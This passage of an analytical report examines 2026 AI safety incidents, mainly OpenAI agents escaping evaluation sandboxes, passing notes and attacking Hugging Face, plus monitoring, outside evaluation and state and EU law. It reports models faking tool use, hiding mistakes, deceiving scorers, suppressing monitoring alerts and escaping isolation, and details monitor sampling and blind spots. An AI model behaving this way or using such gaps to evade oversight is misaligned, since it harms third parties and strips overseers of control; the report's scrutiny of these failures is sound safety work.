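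The alert came eight days after the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers and six days after the attack ended. OpenAI's timeline records no alert about the attack while it was under way.

OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, which counts in its favour. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, contacted the authorities and found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long.

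### The step that should have caught it

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI would never have considered the July prototype for release. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal ones.

The requirement for safeguards during development should therefore have caught the problem. It did not, because those safeguards depend on whether the model is Critical, and a company finds that out by running tests such as ExploitGym with the model's usual protections switched off. The safeguards cannot protect anyone during the test itself, and better elicitation makes the test more dangerous as well as more accurate.

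The same requirement worked better for Astra, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August when it only suspected that the model was Critical, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had treated the July prototype the same way after agents took over the package server in June, it would have had to tighten the isolation before continuing.

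OpenAI's models had weaker safeguards in its own tests than in its products. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. These experiments are preliminary, but in UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, explicit instructions also prevented most of Astra's attacks. OpenAI could probably have included an instruction to stay within bounds in the original test and still measured hacking ability.

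OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to every run in which a model used tools. The monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, as the company acknowledged in a post described in Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI's accounts differ on what its monitors covered. On 18 August, the company wrote that it had concentrated monitoring on internal use of its models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. Eight days later, it wrote in its technical report that the focus had been on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The difference matters because the message board began during training. If monitors covered those runs in May, either they missed the notes or nobody acted on what they found. If they didn't, the gap in monitoring was wider than OpenAI first suggested.

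Full monitoring might still have failed, because people already knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI started only after the attack to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a run.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

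Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений* describes several of them. Models tried to hide mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and passed data to each other through public services. In 27 cases, a research model added stray instructions to summaries of its own work, including one not to obey corporations or governments. The model didn't follow that instruction when it continued the task.

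| Incident | Stage | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team noticed |
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it first |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Evaluation | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert |
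| Anthropic, from April | Evaluation | Models breached three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 at UK AISI, July | Outside evaluation | The model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people | An investigation into the model's behaviour described it |
| OpenAI, disclosed in September | Training | A model added stray instructions to its own summaries | OpenAI found 27 cases |
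| OpenAI, September | Training | A model reached the live internet | A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes |

These incidents all happened before any decision about releasing the model involved, or were unrelated to one, except possibly some tests of models already on sale, such as Sol. In several cases the immediate cause was an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong network setting or an impossible task.

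### Why the counts give no rate

It is tempting to compare companies by how many incidents they have disclosed. The number of known incidents, $k$, depends on the number of runs $N$, the rate of incidents per run $r$, and the share $d$ that the company both detects and discloses:

$$k = N \times r \times d.$$

Suppose one company detects and discloses all six incidents that occurred in 10,000 runs. Its incident rate is 0.06%. Another company also discloses six incidents, but it had a million runs and detected only a tenth of its incidents. It therefore had 60 incidents, and its rate is 0.006%, a tenth of the first company's. Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing the number of runs ($N$) and the fraction of incidents detected ($d$).

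According to Astera, OpenAI cautioned that its September reports came from different models and conditions and could not show how common such behaviour is. The reports also followed a review of millions of past model runs, which OpenAI began because of the Hugging Face attack. Such a search would have increased the number of known cases even if the models' behaviour had not changed.

The data on the July attack are unusually good, but the attack rate still depends on the denominator. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of the total if "tens of thousands" means 20,000, and 0.8% if it means 90,000. Among agents that had already spent hours on the message board, the rate was over 90%. The agents also influenced each other, so counting 700 separate failures would be misleading. To make a rate meaningful, companies would have to publish how many runs they carried out, with which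 tools, and what share they monitored.

### Pauses in training

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research prototype and of models derived from it. It also temporarily stopped frontier models in its research clusters from executing code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. After a model reached the internet in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

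Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. In November it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Halting outside evaluations prevents further accidents of this kind but also leaves fewer people checking what the models can do.

These pauses were probably expensive. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant part of its work on Astra had yet to move to safer systems. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and when they had done enough to continue, and no framework had set the length of the pauses in advance.

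### Isolation and safety cases

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents may break through any single barrier. Untrusted code must run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI has removed the shared package server from this environment.

Independence matters more than the number of barriers. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. But a shared service can offer a way around both, as the package server did. If such a service has a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, the risk of something getting past both barriers is at least 5%, however strong they are.

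OpenAI has proposed, as an ideal, safety cases for reinforcement learning runs, which would extend the usual practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given context". Training takes place before deployment, and the system changes during it.

A safety case for the July evaluation would have had to defend the claim that agents could not reach outside systems, partly by arguing that the package server was secure. OpenAI had evidence from May that it was not. Writing the argument down would have made this evidence harder to overlook, because someone would have had to explain, before the evaluation restarted on 7 July, why the claim still held.

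A weak safety case could still have passed. OpenAI had just repaired every flaw it knew about in the server, and a reviewer might have accepted that as sufficient. The agents were online again within about a day. A useful safety case would have shown what would stop the agents once they found a flaw OpenAI had missed. It would also have needed to list the observations that would invalidate it, such as one agent leaving messages for another, so that a run could not continue after the safety case had failed.

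### Monitoring and the replay test

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and most work with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Anything they flag goes to a second model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and then to investigating agents that can examine the full history. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag.

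Random sampling works much better against a large attack than against a small one. If the classifiers miss an incident that produces only one suspicious episode, the second model has a 5% chance of reviewing it. If the incident produces 50 episodes, each sampled independently, the chance that the model reviews at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. An attack by hundreds of agents would almost certainly appear in the sample, though the second model would still have to recognise it.

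OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating it). With a fixed amount of compute, that leaves about a sixth less for the work itself. A rival that skips monitoring can use that sixth for its own work, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing, so competition could erode this safeguard.

The new rules also address the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a run continued unless staff found a reason to stop it. In July, the agents took more than 11 hours to get from their first stolen Hugging Face server credentials to running commands on the company's servers.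 A response within an hour would have been fast enough then, but might not be with faster agents.

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

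The result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail, and a system designed after an incident should at least detect that incident. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay also doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms in ordinary work, which affects how seriously staff take real ones.

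It isn't entirely clear which escape the monitors caught. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. An alert a little over 30 hours before the breach fits better with a later escape on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and got past the network controls. If so, the new system might have missed nearly two days of earlier internet access, or OpenAI may not have counted that access as an escape.

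The result of an earlier replay depended heavily on OpenAI's judgement of severity. The company tested new safeguards on a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved while staff were using it, and judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. In one of these cases, the model found that a resource was missing, explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The events in May also began when a file was missing and an agent looked for a way around the problem.

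The monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked tool use, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors use. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from those METR received. METR saw only small-scale fakes, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them, so a careful monitor could still have detected them. METR also found that the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which helped the investigators, but future models may disguise theirs.

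The September escape is better evidence than either replay because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But isolation had failed again, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. One detection also can't establish how many escapes the monitors miss, since OpenAI would not know about those.

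### A failure of control, or a system that corrects itself

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The evidence that voluntary control failed is strong. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and it alone decided whether to continue, but Hugging Face suffered much of the damage.

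There is also evidence of correction. OpenAI published details that embarrassed it, including the decision not to stop the run on 27 June, and gave outside investigators over a thousand transcripts. It accepted weeks of delay and a permanent cost for monitoring, and when the next model escaped, people were reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. Its September reports are better evidence of voluntary openness than its July announcement because they disclosed incidents that no victim had already made public.

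But the correction came after the harm. That may be acceptable for stolen code and credentials, which a company can replace. It would be a poor way to learn about the disasters the frameworks exist to prevent.

The timing of OpenAI's responses also fits the pattern from the chemical industry, where companies did better at preventing accidents in their own plants than at reducing pollution. On 27 June, when the agents had not yet disrupted anything OpenAI relied on, it let them continue. It acted quickly on 5 July, after they had disabled its package server, and on 19 July, when they were taking over its research systems. The later alerts also pointed to more serious intrusions, which may fully explain the faster responses. But if incentives played a part, a rule that makes pausing the default is especially valuable, because it doesn't depend on the company being harmed first. OpenAI did stop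 after the September escape, which was unambiguous, but the rule will be harder to follow when an alert is ambiguous and the run is expensive.

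## What outside evaluators can see and say

OpenAI ran the July evaluation, missed the escape and then wrote the main account of what went wrong. Outside evaluators can check such an account, and they may also find problems before an attack. How useful they are depends on what the company lets them see and publish.

### Four levels of access

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface. If the model gives dangerous help, the tester has shown that the safeguards failed. If it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are working. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that understanding why a model behaves as it does requires looking inside it.

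Some testers get the final checkpoint shortly before release. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. This access is enough to measure dangerous abilities before release if the testers have enough time. Some outside testers get less than a week and others get more than 20 working days.

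Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with testing only the final checkpoint. A model may do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. The July prototype illustrates the first problem, because OpenAI never meant to release it and a tester waiting for a final checkpoint would never have seen it.

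Internal documents, such as incident records and monitoring logs, can show whether a company has the procedures it claims and whether staff follow them. They are probably the best evidence of compliance, but a company that chooses which documents evaluators see can leave out unfavorable ones.

An outside evaluator who works inside the company can ask follow-up questions and test early checkpoints, but the developer will still know its own training runs better. Apollo Research accepts this, but argues that outsiders can build expertise on scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) by working with several developers. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks that outside assessments complement but can't replace a company's internal safety work.

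### METR's risk report on four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

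METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

METR's warning looks well-founded in hindsight. When METR published it on 19 May, OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other notes on the package server, and the attack on Hugging Face followed less than two months later. METR hadn't predicted that attack, and it had hedged its warning with the word "plausibly". But OpenAI had taken part in the assessment and still let its agents continue on 27 June. The episode shows that a company can receive a relevant warning and still have the accident. It doesn't prove that the assessment was useless, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI changed anything in response to METR's findings.

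The terms were fairly good for a voluntary arrangement. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, an archived copy of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what unpublished evidence to approve. METR declared that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but without such a declaration they couldn't tell whether a redaction mattered.

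The report was also slightly out of date when it appeared. METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and the report came out 64 days later. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grew by a factor of about 1.4 in those 64 days.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

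The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day reading them, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' overall account is probably sound, since OpenAI's own report supports much of it, but any figure that came from the AI agents could be wrong.

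OpenAI also influenced the scope of the investigation. In a summary, METR and Redwood describe 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as part of the incident, while a web version of METR's report gives 26 June as the start date. Neither period includes the warnings in May. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the run continue in June. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before it began its own work at OpenAI.

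### A pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they could achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

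Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

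OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to an unspecified breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described.

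Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule, OpenAI may have used the rule to get rid of critics, or both may be true. Either way, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder. Evaluators need employees to point out what is missing from the documents, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less.

The three researchers raised this problem themselves in a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. He points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and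 that the rules for staff would be an early test of whether it did.

### The agreements of November 2026

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI kept the partnership. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce test models' behaviour, while Goodfire studies the models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their respective agreements.

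| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; team size unclear | Unclear |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do models' internals reveal about problems in training? |
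| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Selected researchers; OpenAI also approves Transluce's team | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Some findings as the work proceeds |

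OpenAI also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work, unlike the others', is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

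The restriction on staff contact may matter more than it seems. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a problem, and evaluators can speak to a random 50. The chance that at least one of the 50 knows about it is about $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If the company picks the 50, the chance could be higher if it offers its best-informed people, or much lower if it wants to hide the problem.

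The scope is also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators doing such work should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and this may be the most important criticism. The pilots may therefore reveal a lot about OpenAI's models without resolving disputes about compliance, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

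Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly made his promise. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and they get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems. Some limits are reasonable, because a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. But these are reasons to promise less than Altman did.

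### Why the evaluators accepted

Transluce expects to see information that outsiders have generally not had, and it treats the pilot as a first step. OpenAI plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions. Apollo calls its own pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce and Apollo both secured the right to tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

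24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë* notes that Apollo's researchers are also among those who argue that evaluators inside OpenAI could have averted the attack on Hugging Face. That is possible, but OpenAI's own staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. An evaluator would have had to recognise the danger and persuade someone with the power to stop the run. Transluce's terms help with this because it can take concerns directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete findings.

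If the evaluators had refused, the public would have learned less, and OpenAI might have found other evaluators who asked for less. The drawback of accepting is that OpenAI can now cite several respected organisations as proof of its openness. The evaluators' right to describe the restrictions reduces this drawback, but only if they do so bluntly.

### Anthropic's side of the pledge

In its November article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, 24-ore wrote that the idea of embedded evaluators came from Anthropic but that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the terms of any embedded assessment by early December.

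Anthropic had worked with outsiders before the pledge. METR lists a March 2026 test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and a May review of the part of its risk report on automated research. Anthropic may give evaluators as much access as OpenAI does, or more, but nobody can compare the two without published terms. OpenAI's critics could attack its restrictions in detail because OpenAI and its evaluators had disclosed them.

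### Government testers and the White House Accord

Government institutes also test models under voluntary agreements. In 2024, OpenAI promised early access to its next frontier model to the US institute that later became CAISI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the UK and US institutes among its outside testers and said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. Blockchain News writes in an unconfirmed report that OpenAI has since renegotiated its agreements with the US Commerce Department to allow government testing before release.

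Taxpayers fund these institutes, so they don't need a developer's money. They may also have access to classified knowledge, which OpenAI says it would need to study nuclear and radiological weapons fully. But they depend on developers for the models. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major changes such as new tools. The developer would first have to tell UK AISI about the unreleased model, and UK AISI can't force it to do so.

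Outside evaluators' results can also come out after a model's release. On 28 September, UK AISI reported its results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing the model 25 days earlier, though its system card contained some of the figures.

The next day, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

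OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company that has made two overlapping promises can claim success by meeting the easier one.

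### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

Stan Ventures reports that, under its 2025 terms, OpenAI paid outside assessors in money or subsidised computing, whatever their results. METR and Transluce avoid this financial conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still depend on OpenAI for access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets the broader assessment it hopes for in 2027, and an evaluator might soften its criticism to keep such an opportunity. OpenAI also chose all four organisations, and a company that chooses its own assessors can avoid those it expects to be harsh.

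The right to report a refusal gives evaluators some protection. Under Apollo's agreement, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Suppose that 20% of such findings are bad for the company, and that it declines to confirm 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the others. After a refusal, the chance that the finding was bad is

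$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%.$$

A refusal therefore more than doubles the reader's suspicion, which makes refusing less attractive to OpenAI. But more than half of refusals would still concern harmless findings, so a reader couldn't draw a firm conclusion from any one refusal.

OpenAI has the most control over what outside evaluators can publish about its internal models, which are also the models that most need outside scrutiny. An internal prototype was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce's team had found the same behaviour under its current agreement, it could have told the board committee but could not have published the result.

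## Laws that turn the frameworks into legal duties

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers' safety frameworks. The three American laws leave most of the content to the companies. Each company writes and publishes its own framework, and the state can then enforce it.

### How California's law took shape

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that it is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report first outlined the approach that supporters call "trust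 but verify," in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. Anthropic supported the bill.

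The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, protect model weights and manage the risks of internal use. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that with each new frontier model they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and describing any part outsiders played. A system card can serve as this report. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that they can sue over retaliation.

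A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or makes a prohibited statement. The same penalty applies if it "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

### The laws compared

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever the developers have promised in their own policies. The EU's Code of Practice details how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

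| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same companies as in California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries where these help to limit the risk; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
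| Internal use | Counts | Counts, much as in California | Counts mainly for models that reach the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | No | No | The code generally expects outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
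| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it builds on the California and New York laws and also targets catastrophic risks from large frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

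The three state laws could govern the whole American industry. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, because running a different safety process for each state would make little sense. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG warns that some of the state laws may face challenges under a presidential executive order.

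California has also legislated on auditors. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 covers the enrolment of AI auditors. These rules could make audits more trustworthy, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to commission them.

### One breach under each law

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company discovers that one of its agents, during an internal hacking test, broke into another firm and stole code and credentials. The agent ran on an unreleased model. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to a few million dollars.

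California's law covers the model, since its definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the company has to report the breach only if it is a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to the model's weights or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
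2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

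The breach clearly doesn't meet the first three criteria. California therefore doesn't require a developer to report an agent that escapes, attacks a third party's servers and steals from them, unless the agent also deceives the developer.

The attack on Hugging Face might have met the fourth description. Agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some faked their tool use. The exception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control, or that the theft of some code and credentials doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A later disclosure fits the description better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues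 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

New York's definitions largely follow California's, so the main difference is New York's shorter deadline. How Illinois compares depends on how closely it copied those definitions.

How EU law applies depends on whether the model is on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it probably doesn't cover a prototype that the company never intends to sell. If the agent ran on a released model, the company would have a much weaker case for the exemption. The code counts a serious cyberattack as a reportable incident even when nobody is injured, and gives the company five days to report it.

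| | Must the company report it? | To whom, and by when | Maximum fine for one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the agent deceived the company to get around its controls | Office of Emergency Services, 16 March | $1 million |
| New York | Probably the same | State office for frontier AI, 4 March | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU | Probably not for an unreleased model; probably yes for a released one | AI Office, 6 March | 3% of worldwide turnover |

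The company could also owe a fine in California for breaking its own framework, even if it had no duty to report the breach. Its liability would depend on the framework's wording. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", so OpenAI could argue that a research prototype was not covered.

Faster reporting after the attack on Hugging Face would have made little difference, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. A report on the agents' earlier misuse of the package server might have helped more. OpenAI's staff saw that misuse on 27 June. If it had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, a week before the evaluation restarted. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

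### What a fine is worth to a large developer

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. Three percent of that revenue is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum.

To deter a shortcut, the expected penalty has to exceed what the company gains by taking it. Suppose that skipping some tests lets this company release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $20 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the state were certain to find out. A fine at the EU's ceiling would, as long as the chance of incurring it was above

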